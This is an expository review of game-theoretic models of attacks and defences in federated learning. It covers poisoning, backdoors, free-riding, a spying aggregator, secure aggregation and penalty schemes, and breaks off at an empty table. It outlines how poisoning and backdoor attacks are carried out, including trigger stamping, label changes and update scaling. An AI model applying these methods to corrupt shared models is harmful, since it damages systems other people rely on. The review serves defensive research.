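# Game-theoretic models of secure federated learning and the assumption of an honest aggregator

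## How federated learning works and who might cheat

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold separately. Each party trains the model locally on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model over the network. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, which hold photos and typed text that are useful for training but that their owners may not want to upload. Hospitals and financial firms have a similar problem because regulation and competition keep them from pooling their records.

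Clients train the model and send their contributions to a central server, the aggregator, which combines them and sends out a new model. The aggregator never sees the data behind a client's contribution, and the clients never see how the aggregator produced the new model, so either side could cheat without the other seeing it. McMahan and colleagues conceded that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". Researchers use game theory to work out what clients, attackers and aggregators do when they can benefit from cheating.

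### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the aggregator picks a random subset of the clients. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives ten thousand out of ten million phones as a plausible size. The aggregator sends these clients the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client makes a few passes over its own data, computing how the model's error depends on each parameter and adjusting the parameters to lower the error. It then sends back an update, which is the difference between its final parameters and the ones it received. The aggregator combines the updates and applies the result to the shared model.

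The formula that combines the updates is the aggregation rule. In the original method, federated averaging, it is a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, u_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the model in round $t$, $u_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the chosen clients. Each client reports its own $n_k$, so a client can gain influence over the model by overstating it, without changing its update.

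### What one bad update does to an average

Suppose the model has a single parameter and ten clients of equal weight. Nine report an update of 1.0 and one reports −19. The mean is (9 − 19)/10 = −1.0, so the model moves as far as the honest clients wanted, but in the opposite direction. Taking the median instead would give 1.0, the update the honest clients reported.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server combines updates by any weighted sum that gives every client a nonzero weight, a single client that knows the other updates can set the result to any value it chooses. With equal weights, the client calculates what to send by multiplying its target by the number of clients and subtracting the sum of the other updates, which gives the figure of −19: 10 × (−1.0) − 9 = −19. Adding honest clients doesn't prevent the attack,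 because the attacker can send a number larger in magnitude.

In a poisoning attack, a client sends harmful updates or trains on corrupted data to damage the shared model. The usual defence is an aggregation rule that limits the influence of outliers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two such rules, both applied to each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle reported value, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which scores each whole update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and adopts the one with the lowest score.

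In the example, all three rules give 1.0. Krum scores each client by summing the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of attackers the designer allows for. With ten clients and $f = 1$, that is seven neighbours. An honest client has seven neighbours at distance zero, so it scores 0. The attacker is 20 away from every other client, so it scores 7 × 20² = 2,800.

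The example is an easy case for these rules, though, because the honest clients agree perfectly. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) treat this case as trivial in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, since any reasonable rule returns the value that an honest majority all send. Real clients hold different data and send different updates, so an attacker can make a malicious update look like normal variation. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule by its worst squared error relative to how much the honest updates vary, and show that no rule can get this ratio below $f/(n-2f)$. With ten clients, this lower bound is 1/8 for one attacker and 2 for four, and no rule works against five. Krum's guarantee is more limited, since it requires $2f+2<n$, or at most three attackers among ten clients.

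The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes clients that craft updates to defeat Krum, the trimmed mean and the median while knowing only part of what the others send. It also describes Sybil attacks, in which one party registers many fake clients and can push $f$ past the limit the designer assumed.

In another kind of rule, the aggregator compares clients' updates with one it computes itself. Under FLTrust, which *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) summarises along with Krum and the trimmed mean, the aggregator holds a small clean dataset, called root data, and trains on it each round. It then weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of its own update, and gives a weight of zero to any that point away. If the root data yield a positive update in the example, the client that sent −19 gets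 a weight of zero. The formula does not include the number of attackers, but the result depends on the quality of the root data and how the aggregator uses them.

### Backdoors, free-riding and spying

In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the model works normally except when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. It then gives the answer the attacker chose. *FedGame*, by Jia, Yuan and colleagues, describes how attackers take over some clients, stamp the trigger on a share of their training examples, relabel those examples as the class they want the model to predict, and train as usual. Some attackers also multiply the update by a constant before sending it, so that it survives the averaging. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor, so researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with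 the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Stamping more examples strengthens the backdoor but also makes the update easier to recognise.

Free-riders want the finished model, or the payment for helping to train it, without doing the work. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) lists three ways they cheat. A client can return the model it received unchanged, return it with a little noise added, or send the difference between the last two shared models as if it were a new update. Training usually still converges with free-riders present, but the model is worse, and free-riders receive it along with the clients that did the work.

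The remaining way to cheat is to learn other parties' private data from their updates. In an example from Bonawitz and colleagues, a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard commonly has a parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and that parameter changes only if the user typed the word. Anyone who reads the update can list the recently typed words from its non-zero entries. Subtler methods test whether a particular record was in a client's dataset, or reconstruct training examples. The aggregator is in the best position to do this, because it receives the updates of all chosen clients in every round, whereas a client sees only the shared model in the rounds it takes part in. An aggregator willing to break the rules can also tamper with the parameters it sends out. This is the attack in *No More Guessing* (2026), where the clients apply whatever they receive without checking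 it.

### Honest, semi-honest, malicious and rational parties

Cryptographers classify parties by how they might misbehave. An honest party follows the protocol, and others can trust it with sensitive data. A semi-honest party, which many papers call "honest-but-curious", also follows the protocol but keeps the messages it receives and tries to learn private data from them. A malicious party may do anything. *SoK* (2024), a survey of verifiable federated learning, adds the "forger", who may submit false data but otherwise follows the protocol.

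Game theorists also need a rational type of party, which deviates from the protocol only when doing so raises its own payoff. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya contrast rational users with "obedient" ones, who follow the protocol even against their own interests, and consider obedience unrealistic in real distributed systems.

Whether a party is modelled as malicious or rational determines what counts as a defence. A defence against malicious parties has to work whatever they want. *PoCoFL* (2026), a framework for enforcing agreed policies in federated learning, explicitly defines its threat model without regard to why a party deviates. A defence against a rational party only has to make cheating unprofitable, which is usually much easier but requires knowing the party's payoff. A fine of 100 deters a free-rider who would save 10 by cheating, but not a competitor who would pay 1,000 to ruin the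 model.

### Hiding updates from the aggregator

The aggregator needs only the sum of the updates to compute an average. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals only that sum to the aggregator.

Suppose two clients have updates 3 and 5 and use arithmetic that wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12. They privately agree on a random number, say 40, as a mask. The first client adds it and sends 43. The second subtracts it and sends 65, since 5 − 40 = −35, which wraps around to 65. The aggregator learns nothing from either message alone, because the random mask made every number from 0 to 99 equally likely. The messages sum to 108, which wraps around to 8, the true total of the updates. With more clients, each pair agrees on its own mask, and all the masks cancel in the sum.

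This simple version fails when a phone loses its connection, because that client's half of the mask never arrives and the sum is useless. Bonawitz and colleagues let the clients hold encrypted shares of one another's masks, so that enough of the remaining clients can together remove a missing client's leftover masks. But the aggregator could then pretend that a client had dropped out, collect the shares and unmask an update it had received. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask to its update, and the other clients agree to reveal either the paired masks or the private one for each client, never both. The scheme needs more than half of the clients to complete the round if the aggregator is semi-honest, and more than two thirds if it lies about who dropped out.

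Secure aggregation has two limitations that matter for the models in later sections. It hides poisoned updates as well as private data, because an aggregator that sees only a total cannot take a median or compute Krum scores without further cryptography. It also limits only what the aggregator learns, so an aggregator that obtains a total of 8 can still announce a different number unless the clients can verify the result.

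### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. For example, suppose an aggregator pays a client 5 for an update. Training costs the client 2, and a genuine update is worth 8 to the aggregator. The client can also fake the update at no cost. The aggregator can check the update at a cost of 1. A check always exposes a fake, and the client earns nothing for an exposed fake. Each cell gives the client's payoff first and the aggregator's second.

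| | Aggregator checks | Aggregator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Client trains | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Client fakes | 0, −1 | 5, −5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium. If the aggregator never checks, the client does better to fake, and if the client fakes, the aggregator does better to check. If the aggregator always checks, the client trains, and the aggregator could then save money by not checking.

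At equilibrium, both players use mixed strategies, which means they choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Here the aggregator checks 40 percent of the time and the client fakes 20 percent of the time. At those rates, the client's expected payoff is 3 whether it trains or fakes, and the aggregator's is 1.4 whether it checks or not, so neither has a reason to change.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy first and a follower responds to it. If the aggregator can commit to checking slightly more than 40 percent of updates, the client's best response is to train every time, and the aggregator's payoff rises from 1.4 to almost 2.6. This pair of strategies is the Stackelberg equilibrium, or as close to it as possible while the client strictly prefers training. The gain comes entirely from the commitment, so the client must have reason to believe that the aggregator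 will keep it.

A scheme is incentive compatible if honesty is each participant's best strategy when the others are honest. An announced checking rate of 50 percent meets this condition for the client, who would earn 3 by training and 2.5 on average by faking.

Minimax and Bayesian games also recur in this literature. In a minimax game, one player tries to minimise the quantity that the other tries to maximise. Jia and colleagues set up such a game over the trust scores of compromised clients, which the aggregator tries to lower and the attacker tries to raise. In a Bayesian game, players are unsure of each other's type and act on probabilities. In *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), the aggregator has to choose its defence before it knows whether the malicious clients are trying to wreck the model, plant a backdoor or do both.

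The table above leaves out one move, in which the aggregator receives a genuine update, keeps it and declares it a fake. The aggregator then gets a payoff of 8 instead of 3.

### Four roles for the aggregator

Whether a model includes such moves depends on the aggregator's role. In the models of Jia et al. and Li et al., the aggregator is the defender. It chooses how to combine or filter updates, often using root data. Its payoff rises with the quality of the shared model, so it has no motive to spoil it.

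In work on incentives, the aggregator pays the clients. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe a central server that combines the clients' updates, scores each client's contribution and pays a reward based on the score. Only the clients' honesty is in doubt, even though the server does the scoring and holds the money.

The third role is the spy. *A Game-theoretic Framework for Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) models the aggregator as the attacker and the clients as the defenders. The aggregator's payoff is the value of the private data it recovers minus the cost of recovering it, and the clients choose how heavily to distort their updates in response. The paper assumes the aggregator is semi-honest, meaning that it reads everything it receives but never sends out a false model.

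Finally, the aggregator can be a player that may falsify results. Some papers rule this out by assuming a fully trusted server, as *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) does. In *PoCoFL*, a malicious aggregator may publish any list of accepted updates, any result and any purported proof that the result is correct. Kasyap and colleagues describe what such an aggregator might do in practice, such as dropping honest clients' updates, skewing the weights, or colluding with malicious clients and favouring their updates. In the example with ten clients, the aggregator could announce −1.0 even if all ten had reported 1.0, and a client that knew only its own update could not tell this apart from an honest average spoiled by one poisoner.

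## Equilibria of attack-or-defend games

The smallest security game for federated learning has one attacker and one defender, each with two choices. The attacker either poisons the training data or does not, and the defender either runs a defence or saves the resources it would use. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) analyses this game for cars that jointly train a detector of false safety messages. The game's equilibria can be derived by hand, and similar reasoning applies when a server decides which clients to admit or which updates to accept.

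### Attack or not, defend or not

An attack succeeds at rate $r_A$ when the defence is off and at a lower rate $r_D$ when it is on. Attacking costs $c_A$ and defending costs $c_D$, both in the same units as the success rate, so an attack cost of 0.20 offsets 20 percentage points of success. The attacker's payoff is its success rate minus its cost. The defender loses the attacker's success rate plus the cost of any defence.

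Suppose attacks succeed 30 percent of the time without the defence and 10 percent with it, an attack costs the attacker 0.20, and the defence costs the defender 0.05. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −0.15, −0.10 | −0.05, 0 |
| Do not defend | −0.30, 0.10 | 0, 0 |

As in the earlier game between a client and an aggregator that checks updates, no cell of the payoff matrix is a Nash equilibrium, because the attacker benefits from attacking only if the defender does not defend, and the defender benefits from defending only if the attacker attacks.

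With other costs, some cells are stable. Let $\Delta = r_A - r_D$ be the amount by which the defence lowers the success rate, here 0.20. Sagduyu and colleagues derive these conditions for a pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomises:

| Equilibrium | Attack cost | Defence cost | Example: attack cost, defence cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend, attack | at most $r_D$ | at most $\Delta$ | 0.05, 0.05 |
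| Do not defend, attack | at most $r_A$ | at least $\Delta$ | 0.20, 0.25 |
| Do not defend, no attack | at least $r_A$ | any | 0.35, 0.05 |

The table does not include "defend, no attack", the outcome most people would want from a security system. If the attacker is certain not to attack, the defender can save $c_D$ by dropping the defence without losing any protection. This outcome can be an equilibrium only if the defence is free and an attack costs at least $r_D$, and even then the defender gains nothing by defending.

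When the attack cost lies between $r_D$ and $r_A$ and the defence cost lies between zero and $\Delta$, as in the example, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Let $p_A$ be the probability of an attack. A defender who defends expects to lose $p_A r_D + c_D$, and one who doesn't expects to lose $p_A r_A$. The two are equal when

$$p_A = \frac{c_D}{\Delta} = \frac{0.05}{0.20} = 0.25$$

Now let $p_D$ be the probability of defence. An attack succeeds at an average rate of $r_A - p_D\Delta$, and the attacker breaks even when this equals $c_A$:

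$$p_D = \frac{r_A - c_A}{\Delta} = \frac{0.30 - 0.20}{0.20} = 0.5$$

Sagduyu and colleagues obtain the same two formulas. The defender defends half the time and the attacker attacks a quarter of the time. The attacker's average payoff is zero and the defender's is −0.075.

Each player's probability depends on the other side's cost, not its own. If the cost of defence doubles to 0.10, the defender still defends half the time, but the attacker now attacks half the time as well. If the cost of attacking rises to 0.25 instead, the attacker still attacks a quarter of the time, but the defender now defends only a quarter of the time. The defender's average loss stays at 0.075 because more attacks succeed, which offsets the savings on defence. Raising the cost of attacking therefore doesn't reduce the defender's average loss until that cost reaches 0.30, when attacks stop.

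These results assume that both players move at the same time. Commitment would help the defender here, as it helped the aggregator in the checking game. If the defender committed to defending slightly more than half the time, it would lose nothing to attacks, and defending would reduce its payoff by about 0.025 on average.

### Poisoned safety messages between cars

Sagduyu and colleagues estimate the two success rates by simulation. Connected cars broadcast short safety messages with their position, speed and acceleration, and a false message could cause an accident. Each car trains a small neural network to separate benign from malicious messages, using VeReMi Extension, a public dataset of simulated traffic. An earlier study with the same dataset, *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025), used 64,779 messages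 from 100 cars, 94 of which had data to train on.

The simplest way to poison such a detector is to relabel malicious messages as benign. A clean-label attack is harder to catch because it changes the messages' content but not their labels. In 10 percent of the benign messages at each compromised car, the attacker overwrites the features that matter most to the classifier with values above the 99th percentile of those in malicious messages. The network learns that messages with such values can be benign. To measure the attack's success, Sagduyu and colleagues overwrite malicious test messages in the same way and count how many the network classifies as benign.

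Their defence runs once at each car, before training. It gives every message labelled benign a suspicion score with five components:

- whether its features are closer to the average malicious message than to the average benign one;
- how many of its features are as extreme as those of the most extreme malicious messages;
- the share of malicious messages among its 11 nearest neighbours;
- how poorly the benign label fits the network's own prediction;
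- how many near-identical copies exist, since overwriting tends to produce duplicates.

The first two have the largest weights. A message is suspect if its combined score is at least 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The defence relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious and may discard some of the rest.

Without the defence, the attack succeeds more often as the attacker compromises more cars. The defence keeps the success rate low. Accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changes in either case, so the defender's payoff includes no penalty for false alarms.

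The earlier study gives an idea of how much the number of compromised cars matters, though its backdoor attack altered labels. When one car trained alone, Demir and colleagues got the backdoor to work 94 percent of the time by poisoning a tenth of its data. In the network, poisoning ten cars barely raised the average success rate above 20 percent, and reaching 90 percent took 70 cars. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) tested plain label flipping on the same network. Flipping every training label at 25 cars lowered average accuracy from 80 percent to 74 percent, and doing so at 70 cars lowered it to 53 percent, which is close to guessing.

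Sagduyu and colleagues fix the number of compromised cars in advance and use the same attack cost $c_A$ for any number, so a larger attack always appears more worthwhile. The attacker also cannot choose a weaker attack. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), by contrast, each malicious client chooses how much to poison, and at equilibrium it chooses less than full poisoning.

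The attacker also cannot adapt to the defence, which looks for the duplicates and extreme values that this attack produces. An attacker who knew this might add noise to each message or pick less extreme values. The measured $r_D$ is therefore the success rate of an attacker who ignores the defence, and a careful attacker's rate could be higher.

The defence proposed by Sagduyu and colleagues can make attacks less frequent in the mixed region, and only in this limited sense does it support their conclusion that it shifts the system towards equilibria without attacks. Attacks stop completely when $c_A$ reaches $r_A$, and the defence does not affect $r_A$. Suppose that attack costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the success rates from the example and a defence cost of 0.05. Attacks then happen 15 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent without a defence. If defence costs are spread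 evenly over the same range, the figure is 28 percent, because the defence cost is usually too high to justify using it.

This network has no central aggregator, so each car averages its own model with those of the cars in range. The game-theoretic model assumes that even compromised cars do this averaging correctly and run the defence on their own data. That is plausible if the attacker can send a car false messages but cannot change its software. An attacker in full control of a car could skip the defence and send neighbouring cars any model.

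### Deciding which clients to admit

*Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2023) presents an earlier game in which the attacker chooses which clients to poison by flipping their training labels, and the defender chooses which clients to admit. The clients are simulated radio sensors that train a shared model to distinguish two ways of encoding data in a radio signal. A central server averages their models.

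The payoffs are based on the shared model's measured accuracy after 100 rounds, with 1,000 training samples per client and different numbers of admitted and poisoned clients. $U_{k|i}$ is the accuracy with $i$ clients admitted, $k$ of them poisoned. The defender's payoff is this accuracy minus $c_D$ for each client admitted, and the attacker's is the negative of the accuracy, minus $c_A$ for each client poisoned. The "defence cost" $c_D$ is the communication and computing needed to include a client. It does not cover inspecting clients, and the server has no test that would reveal a poisoned one.

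The authors first work out the limits on how much such a test could help. With ten clients, three of them poisoned, and eight places to fill, a perfect choice lets in one poisoned client and the worst choice lets in all three.

The game starts with two clients. Each takes part with probability $q$, and the attacker poisons each with probability $p$. Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi find that, at equilibrium, clients take part less often as the defence cost rises, and the attacker responds by attacking more. As a result, the attacker's payoff does not fall even when its own costs rise.

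This finding depends on the accuracies they measured. In their equations, the attacker breaks even on poisoning a client when

$$c_A = q \times (\text{average accuracy lost by poisoning a client that takes part})$$

If the loss per poisoned client were constant, this equation alone would determine $q$, and the defence cost would not affect participation. The defender's cost likewise has no effect on its own behaviour in the two-by-two game. Participation can fall only because the loss varies with how many clients take part and how many of them the attacker has poisoned. A learning task with different accuracies could give a different result.

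It is also unclear who the defender is. The paper mostly describes a server that admits or rejects clients, but adds that clients may decide for themselves. In the two-client equations, each client maximises its own payoff. A client that takes part loses $c_D$, while one that stays out loses nothing and still benefits from the model the other trains. This is a free-rider problem, which Sagduyu had already studied in *Free-Rider Games for Federated Learning with Selfish Clients in NextG Wireless Networks* (2022).

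Even without an attacker, clients that decide independently whether to join can do worse than a server that controls admission. Suppose that accuracy is 0.5 with no clients, 0.8 with one and 0.9 with two, and that joining costs each client 0.20. The first client to join adds 0.30 and the second adds 0.10, so each is indifferent when the other joins half the time. If both join independently at that rate, nobody trains the model a quarter of the time, and accuracy minus total costs averages 0.55. A server that controlled admission would admit one client every time and get 0.60.

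The problem remains when there is an attacker, although the accuracies change. As long as the second client adds less than the first, the server does better by admitting exactly one, chosen at random if it wants to stop the attacker from predicting which. The published two-client equilibrium therefore describes clients that decide independently whether to join, and it would not be stable if the server controlled admission. Letting clients decide is a poor defence, however, because a client that belongs to the attacker can always choose to join.

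For larger groups, Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi return to a single defender, who picks how many of the $n$ clients to admit while the attacker picks how many to poison. The attacker chooses its targets at random. If the defender admits five clients out of ten and the attacker poisons two, the probability that the admitted group contains exactly $k$ poisoned clients is

$$\frac{\binom{5}{k}\binom{5}{2-k}}{\binom{10}{2}}$$

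This gives a 22 percent chance of admitting no poisoned clients, a 56 percent chance of admitting one and a 22 percent chance of admitting two. On average, one in five admitted clients is poisoned, the same share as in the whole pool. Rejecting more clients without knowing which ones are poisoned would save money but would not change that average share.

In the larger game, the defender's payoff per client falls as the number of clients grows, and the attacker's payoff rises. Raising costs for both sides reduces the attacker's payoff, which it did not do with two clients. Once costs are high enough, the defender gains more from weaker attacks than it loses to its own higher costs. An equilibrium of the two-client game consists of probabilities, whereas an equilibrium of the larger game is a fixed number of admitted clients and a fixed number of poisoned ones that are best responses to each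 other. Such a pair need not exist, as the example with the cars shows. The results depend too much on the set-up to support a general rule about whether higher costs favour the defender.

### Accepting or ignoring each update

A server can also admit every client and then decide which updates to use. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Robust Federated Learning* (Shahrood University of Technology, *International Journal of Engineering*) models this decision as a separate mixed-strategy game between the server and each client. The client sends a good or a bad update, and the server accepts or ignores it. The server uses the Nash equilibrium to calculate the probability that each client provides good updates, and discards the updates it judges to be bad.

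In the experiments, the method found every bad client in every scenario tested and converged within 30 iterations. It was at least 15.8 percent more accurate than recent alternatives in the "flipping" scenario and at least 2.3 percent more accurate with noisy clients.

The server's payoffs alone determine how often a client sends good updates in a mixed equilibrium, so this probability is not an estimate of what the client has actually done. Suppose that accepting a good update is worth 1 to the server, accepting a bad one is worth −4, and ignoring an update is worth 0. The server is indifferent between accepting and ignoring an update when 80 percent of updates are good, so a client playing the mixed equilibrium sends good updates 80 percent of the time. The figure is the same for every client that faces these payoffs. To tell clients apart, the server has to give them different payoffs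 based on the updates they send, and the quality of detection depends on how it sets those payoffs.

The perfect detection rate was also obtained with faulty and noisy clients, which do not respond to the server's choices. A strategic client would mix good updates with bad ones, as the equilibrium predicts, and would be harder to identify. Like the checking game, this game does not model a server that rejects good updates for its own reasons. Other work examines that possibility by making the aggregator the party under inspection.

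### When the players don't know the payoffs

A mixed equilibrium predicts how often attacks happen over many rounds or many similar systems, but not whether the next update is poisoned. For both the vehicular game and the admission game, researchers calculated these frequencies by measuring what a scripted attack achieved, assuming a range of costs, and working out what rational players would do. They did not observe attackers making these choices.

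The defender needs to know the attacker's cost to play the equilibrium, and a small error can greatly increase the defender's loss. In the two-by-two example, a defender who believes that an attack costs 0.20 defends half the time. If the true cost is 0.18, the attacker gains 0.02 on average from each attack and should attack every time. This 10 percent error triples the defender's average loss, from 0.075 to 0.225. If the true cost is 0.22, the attacker does not attack and the defender bears only the cost of defending. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's cost should therefore defend more often than the formula suggests. Defending 60 percent of the time makes attacks unprofitable at any cost above 0.18, and always defending limits the loss to 0.15 in the worst case.

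Some models drop the assumption that payoffs or actions are known. Zhang and colleagues let players choose strategies using only upper and lower bounds on their payoffs, and FedGame re-estimates how far to trust each client in every round. *StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) studies a repeated game in which neither the server nor the attacker sees the other's actions. To avoid detection, the attacker poisons only some of the time. In each round it sets an intensity between 0 and 1 for every client it controls. At 0 the client trains honestly, at 0.5 it contributes nothing, and at 1 it pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction.

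The server tests each client's model on private data to see whether it improves on the last shared model. It averages the results over recent rounds to estimate how likely each client is to be compromised, and adjusts each client's weight to reduce the expected error. As printed, the formula for this estimate has the wrong sign, so it gives helpful clients a high probability of being compromised. The attacker runs similar tests on its own data to guess how much weight its clients receive. Its payoff rises with the model's error and falls as the server trusts the attacker's clients less.

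Twarakavi and Nadendla tested the method on standard datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs. In their experiments, the beliefs converged and accuracy was 10 percent better than existing methods achieved. The players no longer need to observe each other's moves, but the server still needs representative test data, and the designer still has to assume how much the attacker cares about staying hidden.

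### More than one attacker

All these games have a single attacker, who may control many clients. Adding independent attackers to the two-by-two game changes its equilibrium. Suppose there are five, their damage adds up, and one defence works against all of them. The defence then saves 0.20 per attack, so the defender is indifferent between defending and not defending when it expects 0.25 attacks in total. Each attacker attacks only 5 percent of the time, while the defender still defends half the time.

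This calculation assumes that attackers do not interfere with each other, but there is evidence that they do. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021), several attackers plant backdoors in a shared pool of training data, outside federated learning, and each succeeds less often as their number grows. *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) reports similar conflicts between backdoor attackers in a federated system, including attackers that use different methods. In the example, attacking even an undefended system would no longer be worthwhile if competition reduced the success rate to less than 0.20.

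Interference between attackers does not always protect the model, however. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tested up to eight attackers, each with its own trigger and target class, and they still inserted backdoors. To calculate an equilibrium, a defender would need to know how many rival attackers there are and how their success rate changes with that number.

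## Payments and audits that reward honest clients

The attackers in these games want to damage the model, but a client that wants a good model for itself may also have reasons to send false updates. Two shops that train a recommendation model together both benefit from the extra data, but each wants the other's recommendations to be worse. A hospital with unusual patients wants the shared model to fit those patients, even if it fits other hospitals' patients less well. If such clients respond to money, the aggregator can try to make honesty the most profitable strategy.

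### Competitors who benefit from each other's errors

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, start with the simplest learning task, which is estimating an average. Each of $N$ clients has its own sample and is supposed to send the sample's mean to the server. The server averages the reports and returns the result. Client $i$'s reward is

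$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j - \lambda_i e_i$$

Here $e_j$ is the squared error of client $j$'s final estimate, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much client $i$ cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors.

A client can add random noise or a shift to its report. It knows what it added, so it can subtract its own contribution from the server's result and still get an accurate estimate. Its rivals cannot do this, so cheating harms them without harming the client.

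The rivals can protect themselves by relying more on their own data. But as long as the noise is finite, the server's result contains some information, so their best estimate gives it some weight and more noise still harms them. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which everyone's manipulation stays finite.

The outcome is milder if clients avoid sending implausible reports. Suppose there are ten clients and none adds noise with a higher variance than an honest report has. At equilibrium, every client adds as much noise as this cap allows. Collaboration still reduces each client's squared error to 18 percent of what it would be if the client worked alone, but the figure would be 10 percent if everyone were honest.

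### Charging clients whose reports stand out

To restore honesty, Dorner and colleagues charge each client in proportion to the squared distance between its report $m_i$ and the average report $\bar m$. Each client also gets back the average of what the others were charged:

$$p_i = C(m_i - \bar m)^2 - \frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}(m_j - \bar m)^2$$

In the earlier example, nine clients report 1.0 and one reports −19, so the average is −1.0. Suppose 1.0 is correct and the client that reported −19 is a competitor that also measured 1.0. Rivals that rely on the average each have a squared error of 4, so the cheater gains 4. Its report is 18 away from the average and the others are 2 away, so it pays $C(324 - 4) = 320C$. Cheating loses money if $C$ is greater than 4/320, or 1/80.

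In general, the penalty $C$ must exceed $1/((N-1)^2-1)$ for $N$ clients, which is 1/80 for ten clients. The required penalty falls quickly as the group grows, because each client has less influence on the average. With two clients no penalty works, because both are equally far from the average and their payments cancel out.

When everyone is honest, each client's expected payment is zero. With more than two clients, a client does better by joining than by working alone if the others are honest and $\lambda_i$ exceeds $N/(N-1)^2$, which is about 0.12 for ten clients. A client would stay out only if it cared far more about its rivals' errors than about its own accuracy.

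The condition on $C$ expresses money and errors in the same units. If a competitor would pay ten times as much to harm its rivals, the penalty must be ten times as large. The designer therefore needs a reasonable upper estimate of what sabotage is worth to the most hostile client.

Dorner and colleagues also propose a version without money, in which the server adds noise to the result it returns to any client with a suspicious report. A client that relied only on its own data could ignore this punishment and send unlimited noise. The authors overlooked this case until they used a language model to help formalise their results in Lean, a proof-checking language. The corrected theorem assumes that every client gives the server's result some minimum weight.

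For training over many rounds, they apply the monetary penalty in every round. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the noise below any chosen level when clients add random noise in amounts fixed beforehand and the error function is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. They tested the penalty by simulation because neural networks do not meet this last condition.

One test trained a network to recognise characters from 3,597 people's handwriting, and another classified the sentiment of tweets. At each step, three randomly chosen clients sent updates. A third of all clients belonged to a group that added noise to their updates. The reward for cheating was the final model's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) minus the penalties. Adding noise increased this reward when there were no penalties, but with large enough penalties the best amount of noise was close to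 zero.

Honest clients paid little in the handwriting test. Even at the highest penalty rate, 90 percent of them paid less than 0.006 on average, while the strongest noise in the main comparison raised the loss by 0.042. The corresponding figures for tweets were 0.034 and 0.079. Replacing the average with a median did not remove the incentive to cheat, because clients could do as much harm by adding more noise, but the penalties still worked.

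A penalty for reports that differ from the average also falls on honest clients with unusual data. Dorner and colleagues warn that some of these clients could pay a lot, and that those who expect to may not join, even though their data may be what the model most needs. They recommend the scheme only for firms. It is also vulnerable to collusion, because a large enough group can pull the average towards its own false reports and so reduce its members' penalties.

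### Clients with unusual data who exaggerate

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that clients may falsify updates even if they care only about their own accuracy. In its example, four clients train a model with one parameter, $x$. Client 1's loss is $x^2$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. The losses of clients 2, 3 and 4 are lowest at 1, 2 and 0.5, and client 3's loss rises three times as steeply as the others. Each client sends its gradient, which is the slope of its loss at the current value of $x$, and the server moves $x$ against the average gradient.

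Training settles at $x = 1.25$ if everyone is honest and at 0.94 if client 1 triples its gradients. Tripling them reduces client 1's loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises client 3's from 3.69 to 5.39. Client 3 could respond by exaggerating in the other direction. Chakarov and colleagues analyse such a contest for estimating averages and find that, with many clients, exaggeration at equilibrium increases everyone's error.

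Their remedy is to charge clients for the size of their updates. In each round, client $i$ pays

$$p_i = C\left(\lVert m_i\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m_j\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\lVert m_i\rVert$ is the length of its update. A negative payment is money received. The payments always add up to zero, so the server has nothing to gain from setting them high, provided it passes the money on. The table applies the rule to the four clients at $x = 1.25$, with everyone honest.

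| Client | Preferred $x$ | Gradient sent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
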